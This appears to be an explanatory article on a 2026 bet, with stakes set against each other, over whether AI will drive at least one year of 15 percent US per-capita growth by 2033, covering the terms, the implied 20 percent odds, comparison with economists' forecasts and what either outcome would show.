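*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a wager that five people made in August 2026 on whether explosive growth will occur by the end of 2033. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked a total of $60,000 that it will. Benjamin Moll, who doubts that AI will automate the whole economy so soon, staked $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho staked another $200,000 against it.

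The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15 percent above the highest quarterly figure recorded at least a year earlier. Measuring from the previous peak excludes recoveries from recessions. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and returned to 100 within a year, it would have grown by 18 percent from its low, but the fast-growth side would not win. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.

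The stakes imply a probability at which neither side expects to gain or lose money:

60,000 / (60,000 + 240,000) = 0.20

Presumably the fast-growth side thinks the chance is higher than that 20 percent and the other side thinks it is lower. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen may need to believe it is well above 20 percent, because they would win only in a much richer world, where the money would probably matter less. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls the disagreement genuine and sides with Moll.

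The gap between the bet's 15 percent and the survey's 3.5 percent overstates their disagreement. One year of 15 percent growth and four years of 2.4 percent average 4.8 percent. That is within the economists' median range for growth to 2030 in the rapid scenario, which is 1.2 to 5.5 percent, with a 10 percent chance of higher growth. The survey also has no growth forecast for 2030 to 2033, the years most likely to decide the bet.

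A win for the fast-growth side would show that scarce physical work had not prevented at least one year of explosive growth, but not that physical AGI had arrived, since software, robots or a construction boom could each have contributed. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP grows by 15.4 percent in a year without any advance in robotics. Output per person would fall just short of the target if the population grew by more than about 0.35 percent, though a result that close would have to wait for a later official estimate.

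Moll and Ho would win the bet even if output per person grew by 14 percent a year for seven years, making Americans two and a half times as rich. They would probably also win if robots became capable of all manual work in 2032. In Binder's fastest transition, energy output takes 4.3 years to double after full automation, so most of the acceleration would come after the bet ended. A win would count against forecasts that software AGI will spread through the economy within a few years, but it would be weak evidence about how fast an economy with capable robots could eventually grow.
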